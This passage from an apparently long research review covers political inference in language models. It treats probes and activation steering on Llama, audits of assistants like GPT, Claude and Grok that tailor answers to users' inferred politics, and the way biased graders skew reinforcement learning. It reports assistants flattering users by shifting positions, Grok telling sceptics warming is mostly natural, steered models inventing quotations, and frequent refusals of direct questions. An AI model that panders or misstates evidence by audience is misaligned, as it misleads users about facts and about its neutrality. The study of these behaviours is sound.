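Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in their 37 tasks. Without correction, the false positive rate was between 30 and 38 per cent, even when human labels replaced some of the model's. Confidence-driven inference cut it to about 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it greatly. But the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

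They also found that using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall error rate of about 20 per cent, lower on average than the rate for any method that included a model. This seems to contradict Gligorić and colleagues, whose method should never do worse than human labels alone, but that guarantee applies to large samples. Many of the labels in the 37 tasks are rare, so a small sample may contain too few examples of them to estimate a model's errors well. Baumann and colleagues sometimes had to change the settings because the standard ones failed. A correction is more likely to help when the model is accurate and the label is common, as in the two-outlet example.

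*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises that expert labels for 5 to 10 per cent of the texts are typically enough for a correction, but the number of labels matters more than the percentage. Ten per cent of a million tweets is plenty, whereas the study in the two-outlet example, also with 10 per cent labelled, would usually miss a six-point difference.

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If the human coders read a statement as more right-wing because they know which party made it, the corrected results will include that bias too.

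## Do models represent a writer's politics internally, and does it affect what they write?

Researchers who have a copy of a model can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These numbers predict a writer's party better than the model does when asked. Changing them changes what the model writes. It's much less clear that an ordinary user's words have the same effect.

### How probes and steering work

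A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the author's party, from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights, scaled to a total length of 1, form a direction ω. The score for an activation h is its projection onto that direction:

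s = h · ω = h₁ω₁ + h₂ω₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆ω₄₀₉₆

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the direction was (0.6, 0.8), with positive scores meaning Republican. An activation of (2, 1) would score 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and an activation of (−1, 0.5) would score −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2.

Activation steering changes the activation while the model is writing. To push the text one way, researchers add a multiple of the direction, and to remove the direction they subtract the projection:

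steered: h′ = h + αω

removed: h′ = h − sω

Adding 3ω to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5. Removing the ω direction from (2, 1) instead gives (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. In either case, the model continues its computation from the altered numbers.

A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. Steering tests whether the direction can affect the output.

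### Reading the party of a tweet's author

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) applied both methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chatbot version of the model, using 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When shown one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party, the model was right 64.4 per cent of the time.

Tam then trained a probe on the activations at each layer. In the first few layers, the probes did little better than chance. They improved quickly up to layer 14 and only slightly after that. The layer 18 probe had an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets left out of its training.

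AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why 64.4 per cent and 0.945 aren't comparable

Accuracy depends on the cutoff score a classifier uses to separate the parties, while AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier that scores every Republican tweet above every Democratic one has an AUC of 1, but it could still be right only half the time if its cutoff is so high that it labels every tweet Democratic.

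Tweets that contain no sign of party, such as Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus", also lower AUC less than they lower accuracy. Suppose 30 per cent of each party's tweets are like this and score near the boundary, while the classifier gets all the others right. It guesses on the 30 per cent, so its accuracy is 85 per cent. But a pair of tweets, one from each party, can be in the wrong order only if both are uninformative. That is true of 9 per cent of pairs, and half of those will be in the right order by chance, so the AUC is 0.955.

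*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up, gives figures from which the probe's accuracy can be estimated. Democratic tweets averaged a score of −0.086 (standard deviation 0.073) and Republican tweets 0.080 (standard deviation 0.097). If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a boundary at zero would classify about 84 per cent of tweets correctly. The better comparison is therefore between 64 and 84 per cent.

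Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show, and that this information implicitly affects its framing and tone. The first part is probably right, since *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes similar findings for other kinds of information. But the probe had the advantage of training on a huge number of labelled tweets, while the model was given no examples. Some of what the probe learned may also be specific to individual members. There are hundreds of tweets per member, and Tam doesn't say whether the probe was tested only on members it hadn't been trained on. If it wasn't, it could have learned one senator's favourite slogans in training and recognised them in the test.

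A model can also exceed 64.4 per cent accuracy when it has more than one message from the same person. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that accuracy for forum users rose substantially when the researchers pooled predictions from many of each user's posts. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 tweets, each classified with 64.4 per cent accuracy, would be right about 93 per cent of the time.

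### Predicting lawmakers' positions from their names

An earlier study used roll-call positions instead of party labels. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three models from 2023 (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B) to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians. Each prompt contained little more than the politician's name.

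The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens (Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads). The probes predicted the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores, a version of the roll-call measure that runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For politicians left out of the training, predictions from the best single head in each model had a rank correlation of 0.85 or 0.86 with the true scores. Averaging predictions from the best 32 heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. More flexible non-linear probes did no better overall.

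Much of this correlation could come from party alone, as with the correlations for tweets from both parties. If Congress had two equal-sized parties whose voting records didn't overlap, a probe that detected only each member's party would have a rank correlation of 0.87.

The models also had no text to judge, as when GPT-3.5 placed European parties from their names. To test whether the models had simply memorised the roll-call scores, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts naming 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with published ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. This makes memorised roll-call scores an unlikely explanation, but the models could still have relied on the outlets' reputations.

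### What happened when researchers changed the direction

Kim and colleagues then steered the three models as they wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech. They varied the steering strength from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative) and had GPT-4o rate each essay's politics. On a sample of 21 essays, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum.

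Stronger steering produced more liberal or conservative essays. Steering strength correlated with the essays' ratings at 0.61 for Llama, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna, so it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in ratings for Llama and about 15 per cent for the other two. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40 per cent of the essays were coherent. Steering also worked when Llama wrote about a law and a strike that came after its training data ended, so it wasn't just retrieving stored opinions about them.

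Tam tested steering on 150 prompts about contested issues, each time shifting the activation by 15 to 30 per cent of its size. The table summarises the five examples the paper shows in full.

| Prompt | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would… | Harm patient care and doctors' autonomy | Insure everyone, "more equitable and effective" | Be "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
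| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would… | Help low-paid workers but cost some jobs | Raise earnings for 41 million workers | Cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would… | Cause a public health crisis | Be "reckless" | Raise costs for people who are already ill |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be… | A disaster for democracy | A "grave threat" to democracy | "A power grab by Trump" |
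| Bernie Sanders represents… | Vermont in the Senate | The progressive wing of his party | "The radical left" |

Several completions contained quotations that Tam couldn't trace to any real statement. The model attributed the attack on Medicare for All to a Republican congressman, with an invented estimate of the tax increase, and attributed the "grave threat" to Barack Obama. The people were real and usually belonged to the side the model was being pushed towards, which makes the quotations more believable. But the model also invented a newspaper byline for the Supreme Court prompt when the direction had been removed, so amplification can't be the only cause.

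Tam describes the changes as systematic and predictable, but the examples are mixed. Pushing the model right produced an argument against repealing Obamacare, and also an attack on Trump followed by an argument that a larger Supreme Court would be constitutional. The follow-up acknowledges that amplification sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. The first paper doesn't report how often each outcome occurred. It also doesn't compare the results with pushes in a random direction, which would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

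Pushing the model along this direction also changed its answers to some prompts that don't mention politics. Asked where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. Its advice on home energy stayed nearly the same.

### Why removing the direction didn't produce neutral text

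Removing the direction gave a bland description of Bernie Sanders but a conservative criticism of Medicare for All and a left-leaning defence of Obamacare. Tam suggests three possible reasons:

- The model may have a general lean that is spread across its weights and not concentrated in one direction.
- Partisanship may occupy several directions, of which the probe found only the strongest.
- Later layers may rebuild the partisan signal after its removal at layer 18.

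The follow-up points to a fourth reason, which is that a score of zero isn't neutral. Tam gave the same model 84 prompts, many of them on political issues, and its answers were balanced. Yet the average score was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet. Setting such a score to zero moves it towards the Democrats by about the gap between the two parties' average tweets.

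The follow-up also includes an unsteered answer to "Medicare for All would" that describes the proposal neutrally, so removing the partisan direction seems to have made the text more partisan. But the two papers may have presented the prompt differently, since the unsteered answer reads like a chatbot's reply and the text with the direction removed reads like an opinion article. Without an unsteered completion from the first experiment, we can't tell what the removal changed.

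### Party, topic or style?

The probe learned whatever separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones, which could include subjects, slogans and punctuation as well as beliefs. Probes for other properties have the same problem. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) explains that a probe for grammatical categories may recognise individual words and predict the category from them.

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to see what the direction contained. This second model rewrites each activation as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large dictionary. Five of the ten features that best predicted party had recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic.

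Even these features reflect both ideology and which party held the presidency. Republicans were in opposition for the last two years of the data, so criticism of the administration was a good sign of a Republican author. A socialist who attacks Biden from the left might therefore get a Republican score.

Style also affects the score. On 83 of the 84 prompts in the follow-up, the largest contribution came from a feature that responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language, whatever the subject. Of the 20 tweets Tam examined for this feature, 18 were by Republicans. A chatbot that answers in numbered lists therefore gets a slightly more Republican score, although this feature added only about 0.03 to the average score of 0.169.

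In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that a single political axis mixes up separate concepts, so they learn a direction for each of several dimensions. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* recommends separating policy views from party identity, because its steering experiments on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B biased the models' answers to concrete policy questions but not their partisan identity.

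### Would an ordinary user's words have the same effect?

To show that a model adapts its text to a user's politics through such a direction, researchers need evidence that the user's words change the activation and that this change alters the answer. Chen (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, tested both steps for users' age, gender, education and social status. Tam shows that politicians' tweets produce different activations and, separately, that a forced change in the activation alters the output. Tam's experiments don't test whether a user's own words change the activation and thereby alter the answer.

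There are two reasons to doubt that the steps fit together this well. The first is that a direction found in one kind of text may not work in another. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B for 13 user attributes, including political orientation, using prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. The probes had average F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where the correct answer was whatever the model itself inferred about the user when asked. Probes trained on natural conversations reached 0.70 to 0.72, so the information was present, but the first probes had learned directions that missed much of it. A probe trained on congressional tweets could fail in the same way, because those tweets are full of explicit political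 cues.

The second is that a change in the score doesn't always change the text. In the follow-up, Tam steered individual political features in both the chatbot version of Llama and the base model, which hasn't had the later training that turns it into a chatbot. After a strong push along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chatbot still gave a balanced description. The push moved both models' scores by 1.46, several times the gap between the average scores of the parties' tweets. Tam concludes that the later training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output. If so, a user who moves the score by a much smaller amount may not change the answer. But a real message changes many parts of the activation at once, and some of those may still affect the text.

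*Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models change their stance in response to politically loaded wording, but that finding doesn't show how the wording affects them internally. The closest test of the internal process concerns race, gender and age. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and ended each with a request for five films. They measured how much the cues changed the model's activation, as a share of its usual size, and how much they changed the recommendations.

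In the conditions where the cues clearly affected the recommendations, conversations with larger internal changes usually had larger changes in the films too, with correlations of up to 0.87. Where the cues had little effect on the films, the correlations were weak. The researchers also averaged the internal changes into a direction and removed it with

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where v is the direction and an α of 1 removes it exactly. In Qwen3 8B, an α of 5 cut the share of films associated with the cued race by 9 to 13 percentage points, while a random direction made almost no difference. For some models, though, removing one attribute also weakened the effect of another.

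This is much better evidence that ordinary words can affect output through a measurable internal change. It doesn't show that the model inferred anyone's race, because someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get related films just because of the topic. Politics would raise the same problem, since a user who complains about gun laws is bringing up a topic as well as indicating which party they likely support.

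Most of this work also uses small models. Yan and colleagues tested models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, has extended the ideology probes to newer models that handle images as well as text, and Nourji (2026) to the European Parliament. But outside researchers can't examine the activations of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Even for an 8-billion-parameter model, Tam had to store 6.6 terabytes of activations.

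## Do assistants change their answers to fit the politics they infer?

Researchers can test assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok by inventing users who differ only in their politics and comparing the answers each user gets. The answers often differ, though it's less clear why.

The process under study begins when a user reveals something political, such as a belief that life starts at conception. The assistant estimates the user's politics, then changes whether it takes a position, which position it takes, or how it words the answer. The user sees only one conversation, so they can't notice the change.

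A stated identity is one the user names, as in "I'm a conservative Republican". An inferred identity is one the assistant works out from other clues, such as the user's opinions on abortion and guns. Most people reveal their politics through clues like these.

### Scripted users and six assistants

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4 31B. The conversations covered five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza.

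Each user had a randomly assigned identity. On the first three topics, identities had five levels, from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. On the Nazi period, users were either sympathetic or neutral, and on pineapple they were for, against or indifferent. Another group revealed nothing about themselves. There were 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity.

The user spent seven messages on small talk and opinions without naming a party or ideology. They then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a straight answer.

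Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each answer took a position and, if it did, scored it from 0 to 10. An answer that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal, not as a centrist position. The two judges agreed on 93.9 per cent of these labels. The comparison with human scoring was more limited, because it used 700 answers from a pilot with an earlier GPT model and the judges scored only 145 of them. Those scores had a correlation of 0.74 with a person's scores.

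The table shows the results for abortion on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The positions are based only on answers that took a position.

| System | Took a position: strongly conservative users | Took a position: strongly liberal users | Average position: strongly conservative users | Average position: strongly liberal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 76% | 90% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
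| Claude | 35% | 5% | Moderate | Moderate |
| Grok | 14% | 24% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 26% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral | 9% | 31% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Gemma | 0% | 0% | – | – |

GPT moved its answers more for strong conservatives (about 2.0 points) than for strong liberals (about 1.6), measured from the 6.79 average of its first answers to users who revealed nothing. Its final answers still fit Timoneda's description, in which GPT accommodates liberals strongly and gives conservatives only a compromise.

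Claude refused 97 per cent of the time with everyone except strongly conservative users. That is unequal treatment, but Claude didn't simply agree with these users, since some of its answers to them leaned liberal. When they said that abortion should be illegal with no exceptions, all of Claude's replies argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Claude may have been reacting to that claim more than to the users' politics.

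Grok shifted its answers toward users' politics only when the users were conservative. It gave strong conservatives an answer almost totally opposed to abortion, but gave strong liberals one slightly on the restrictive side of the middle.

DeepSeek and Mistral refused to answer about three quarters of the direct questions, but they had often taken sides in earlier replies. When users summarized their own views, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

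Most systems refused so often that their average positions could be misleading. Timoneda checked this by assuming that a change of identity can only add answers. DeepSeek answered liberals more often than conservatives, so about 40 per cent of its answers to liberals are surplus. Dropping that share from either the top or the bottom of the scale leaves a gap between the two groups of 7.8 to 8.4 points. For Claude, the same calculation gives a gap of −0.4 to 4.6 points, so its position may not have moved.

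### Catalonia, climate change and pizza

The next table shows the average position of answers given to users at the two ends of each topic. Higher numbers mean more support for independence, or stronger agreement that climate change is serious and mainly caused by humans. The pizza column is calculated from the published slopes and shows the gap between answers to fans and opponents of pineapple on pizza.

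| System | Independence: unionist and pro-independence users | Climate: sceptical and accepting users | Pizza: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.80 and 6.95 | 9.98 and 10.00 | 5.1 |
| Claude | Refused 96% | 9.82 and 9.94 | 3.8 |
| Grok | 1.38 and 2.07 | 6.78 and 8.35 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.74 and 9.81 | 9.97 and 10.00 | 6.7 |
| Mistral | 2.94 and 7.39 | 9.97 and 10.00 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | Refused all | 9.47 and 10.00 | 7.6 |

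Every system adapted its answers about pizza to the user, so the refusals on abortion don't come from an inability to adapt. Every system also condemned Nazism, no matter who asked.

Some systems behaved quite differently on abortion and Catalan independence. DeepSeek refused most abortion questions, but on Catalonia its stated position shifted with the user's across almost the whole scale. Claude answered users on one side of the abortion debate more often than those on the other, but refused nearly everyone on Catalonia. Grok was the system that answered selectively on Catalonia, taking a position in 56 per cent of its answers to strong unionists and 5 per cent of those to strong supporters of independence.

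On climate change, Grok's first answers to users who revealed nothing averaged 9.64. Grok told sceptical users that the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated in between 22 and 31 per cent of its answers. It also gave weaker answers to users who accepted the science than to those who revealed nothing, which agreement with the user can't explain. Gemma's answers stayed consistent with the science, but it refused to take a position in almost half of its answers to sceptics.

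### Guns, and a new version of Grok

In the abortion conversations, the user later asked whether people should have free access to guns, a subject they hadn't mentioned before. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's views on abortion. On a scale from 0 (free access) to 10 (near-total restriction), its answers to strong conservatives averaged 3.08, while its averages for the other groups were between 4.46 and 5.33. Grok answered just "Yes" to strong conservatives 16 times out of 46, and never to liberals.

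The size of this effect is uncertain. It is clear in GPT-5.5's scores but not statistically significant in Claude's, because Claude gave a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same score. The test also made a spill-over more likely, because the user had just asked the system to describe their politics.

Timoneda had run the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study. Grok 3 shifted its answers toward the user's politics, whether the user was liberal or conservative. Its answers to strong liberals averaged 9.24, compared with 4.41 for Grok 4.3. With refusals scored as 5, the two versions' overall averages are 5.10 and 4.72, so a standard bias score would barely have shown the change. The results don't show whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can repeat the earlier test because Grok 3 is no longer available.

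### How well did the systems guess a user's politics?

After the main questions, the user asked the assistant to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). The table shows the average guesses in the abortion conversations.

| System | Users placed, of 250 | Strongly conservative | Moderately conservative | Undecided | Moderately liberal | Strongly liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
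| GPT | 73 | 0.33 | 3.07 | 5.00 | 5.97 | 8.44 |
| Claude | 80 | 3.83 | 4.17 | 6.62 | 6.67 | 7.93 |
| Grok | 248 | 0.06 | 2.12 | 5.00 | 5.22 | 9.78 |
| DeepSeek | 167 | 0.08 | 3.21 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 9.93 |
| Mistral | 128 | 3.10 | 4.05 | 6.10 | 6.45 | 7.97 |
| Gemma | 124 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 5.00 | 5.12 | 9.98 |

All six systems put the five groups in the right order. The accuracy of their scores is harder to judge, because the invented users had opinions on only one subject and no true overall score. If the groups belong at 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, Grok's group averages are off by a mean of 0.6 points and Claude's by 2.0.

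On climate change, GPT gave a number in only 4 of 250 conversations, and Claude placed strong sceptics slightly to the left of moderate ones. Timoneda's conclusion that every system placed users correctly therefore overstates the climate results.

The systems that were better at guessing users' politics didn't tailor their answers more. Gemma separated conservatives from liberals most sharply but refused every abortion question. Claude, which separated them least, was the only system to answer strong conservatives much more often than strong liberals. Counting refusals as 5, the correlation between how strongly a system's guesses followed the user's identity and how strongly its answers did is 0.08, though six systems are too few to establish much.

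Within a single system, the guesses about users' politics and the answers both depended on the script, so they would be correlated even if the guesses had no effect on the answers. A better test would check whether, among users with identical scripts, those the system happened to place further right also got more conservative answers. Timoneda doesn't report such a test. The systems also made their guesses after answering, so the guesses show what the systems could infer about a user, but not whether they had used it in their answers.

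### Do the models classify the user or echo the words?

Most of these users gave an opinion about abortion and then asked about abortion. An assistant could treat them differently by agreeing with them or adopting their vocabulary, without classifying their politics.

*Framing the Narrative* shows that a question's vocabulary alone can change a model's answer. It tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Switching the terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. It reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2 per cent for the three commercial ones.

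Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points. For example, one version might stress the pressure immigrants put on public services, while the other might stress their contribution to growth. But the two versions were separately written statements, so part of the difference may come from agreement with the assumption itself.

A third test kept the question the same and added a short biography of the user. The difference between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect, so the models adjusted their answers to a stated ideology but hardly inferred one from demographic details.

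Loaded terms frame the issue as well as hint at the speaker's politics, so they can't show which of the two changed an assistant's answer. A better test states the user's politics without saying anything about the issue. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) did this with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by putting one sentence before each survey question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

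Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of 500 partisan questions. With it, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. With a matching sentence from a progressive Democrat instead, it rose to between 85 and 93 per cent. Introducing the user as an academic researcher made almost no difference, so the models weren't reacting to just any introduction.

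Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, but that ratio depends on their measure, which compares whole distributions of answers. At the midpoints of the ranges above, the rightward shift is about three times as large in percentage points and less than twice as large in log odds, which account for the fact that a share can't exceed 100 per cent.

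They also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a progressive user and 19 per cent for a conservative one. The models may therefore assume a left-leaning user by default, although what a model reports about a user doesn't necessarily drive its answer.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 models responded to a user's political identity and opinion separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. Each prompt included the user's political group, an opinion, both, or neither, and the opinion-only prompts had every sign of identity removed. The models that shifted most in response to opinions weren't always the ones that shifted most in response to identities, which suggests two partly separate tendencies. When a prompt included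 both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. However, the prompt presented the identity as background for the answer, which may have encouraged the models to use it.

Researchers can also ask an assistant about subjects the user never raised, as Timoneda did with guns. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, a set of Republican or Democratic opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. They entered the opinions either as custom instructions in the user's settings or through conversations that led ChatGPT to save them to its memory, then asked eight questions in new chats.

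When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and tighter border enforcement under the Republican instructions, and universal education and action on climate change under the Democratic ones. None of the opinions in the instructions mentioned churches, borders or the climate, so ChatGPT seems to have done more than repeat what it was given.

The study's numbers are less convincing. It compared answers by Jaccard similarity, which is

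similarity = distinct words in both answers / distinct words in either answer

The two Republican versions had an average similarity of 0.23, no higher than the 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic versions that used memory. With only one or two answers to each question, chance could explain much of the variation. Answers given without stored opinions were closer to the Democratic versions (0.31 and 0.32) than to the Republican ones (0.25 and 0.26).

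In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had language models play users who never stated their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards these users' initial views in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. Both assistants also recommended different news sources to users with different politics, which is hard to explain as agreement with a stated opinion.

Echoing could therefore explain many of the differences on subjects the user has already discussed, but it doesn't explain well why answers change when the user gives only a label or raises a new subject. Those changes don't prove that the model classifies the user, either. If opponents of abortion often defend gun rights in the training text, a user's opposition to abortion could make a defense of gun rights more likely even if the model makes no estimate of the user's politics. Researchers have found internal directions for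 partisanship in small models, which might help decide between these explanations, but they can't look for such directions in commercial assistants.

### Whose arguments do models accept?

Models don't simply side with the user. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org and ran nearly 150,000 more with simulated users. They recorded how often each of four open models from the Qwen and Llama families accepted or strengthened a user's argument.

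By the fifth turn of the reconstructed debates, the models accepted 39.0 per cent of left-wing users' arguments, 15.5 per cent of right-wing users' and 3.3 per cent of radical-right users'. But real debaters choose their own topics and positions, and adjusting for this and other differences reduced the gap between left and right to 7.6 percentage points.

In one set of simulated debates, users with different politics defended the same position for different reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because it extends the power of the state. When the position was conservative, the models accepted 37.0 per cent of left-wing users' arguments but only 10.8 per cent of radical-right users'. Across all positions, the adjusted gap between left and right was 13.6 points.

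The researchers also gave the models both sides of a Debate.org debate in one conversation. The models preferred left-wing participants in 61 per cent of the comparisons that included them, and right-wing participants in 33 per cent. A model that only agreed with the current speaker wouldn't produce that difference.

But these users revealed their politics through their arguments, so the models may have favored the arguments rather than the people making them. To tell which, researchers would have to attach different identities to the same argument.

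The preference also depends on training. After further training on political articles from Wikipedia, Qwen3-8B accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 points more often than right-wing users' arguments. After training on Grokipedia's versions of the articles, it accepted left-wing users' arguments 1.2 points less often.

### Should an assistant adapt to a user's politics?

An assistant can't answer some questions usefully without knowing something about the user. A voter who asks which candidate suits them needs an answer based on their priorities. Someone who distrusts drug companies may learn more about vaccines from an explanation that starts with how regulators check the companies' data. Refusing also leaves the user with less help.

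The main argument against adapting answers to users' politics is that users with different politics may come away with different understandings of the facts, and each will think theirs is the assistant's ordinary answer. People asking about politics may also be ambivalent, angry or testing an idea, as the essay *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* points out. An assistant that agrees with them may strengthen a view they were still considering. *Framing the Narrative* didn't test whether this makes people more polarised.

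These arguments are compatible if an assistant adapts its examples and vocabulary but keeps the evidence and the main opposing arguments the same. Grok's climate answers don't meet that standard, because Grok gave sceptics a different account of the science. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu similarly propose personalising answers for tasks that don't need neutrality, but not for requests for information.

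An assistant could also tell users when their political views have affected an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish policies calling for political neutrality, but Timoneda found that neither company specifies how to treat a user whose politics the system has inferred.

### What happens when the inference is wrong?

A woman may oppose abortion on religious grounds but want strict gun control. If an assistant infers from her view on abortion that she is also conservative on guns, it may give her a case for gun rights, and she may think it gives everyone that answer. If 70 per cent of people who share her view on abortion also support gun rights, the inference will be wrong for the other 30 per cent.

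The harm from misjudging a user's politics depends on the system and the topic. If GPT's answers on abortion depend on its estimate of the user's politics, they would be about 3.6 points more restrictive if it mistook a strong liberal for a strong conservative. Gemma might not give the user a position. A student who repeats a relative's doubts about climate change, hoping to learn how to answer them, could look like a sceptic and get a refusal.

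Memory can carry a mistake into later conversations. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tried to make ChatGPT remember that a user supported vaccination, it first saved a note about where to share vaccine information. They noticed the mistake because they were checking, and later deleted the note. Someone who doesn't know that the memory exists would have no reason to suspect that a wrong guess about their politics was affecting the answers.

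## What happens when ideology scores are used to grade or train other models?

When a developer has one language model grade another's answers and trains on the grades, a mistake in judging ideology can affect the answers everyone gets, whereas an assistant that misjudges one person's politics affects only that person's answers.

Developers use automated graders because people can't read and score enough answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and training changes the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

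### How a grader's error becomes behaviour

Suppose a developer wants political answers to sit at 3 on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), but the grader places every answer half a point too far right. The reward is

reward = 1 − |grader's score − 3|

| True position of the answer | Grader's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

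Training pushes the answers towards 2.5, half a point left of the intended centre of 3.0. The developer won't notice this in the grader's scores, which average 3.0. More generally, if the grader's error is e, the trained answers settle at 3 − e.

Whether the training does harm depends on where the model started. A model that starts at 2.0 moves to 2.5, which is an improvement. A model that starts at 3.0 also moves to 2.5, but the grader's average score for it falls from 3.5 to 3.0, so training appears to the developer to have removed a bias when it has created one.

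A constant shift matters here because the developer is aiming for a fixed point on the scale, whereas it is harmless when researchers only rank parties. Random errors do less damage because they don't consistently push answers to one side. But a grader's errors may depend on the topic. If it scores answers about immigration half a point too far right and answers about climate change half a point too far left, the trained model will lean left on immigration and right on climate change. Its average across the two topics will still be exactly 3, even when measured accurately.

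Scores can have this effect even when they aren't used in training. A developer who tests several versions of a model and releases the one the faulty grader scores closest to 3 will also tend to choose a version near 2.5.

A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and models often make the same ones. To find where the centre of a grader's scale is, a developer needs answers whose positions people have already agreed on.

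### Where three judges placed a balanced answer

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, ran a small check of this kind. Their benchmark puts eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as living in a city that has just declared itself a sanctuary city, and has three models judge the answers. The judges were Grok 4.1, which had seemed to lean right in early tests, GPT-4.1 mini, which had seemed to lean left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had seemed to fall in between. Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also among the eight models tested.

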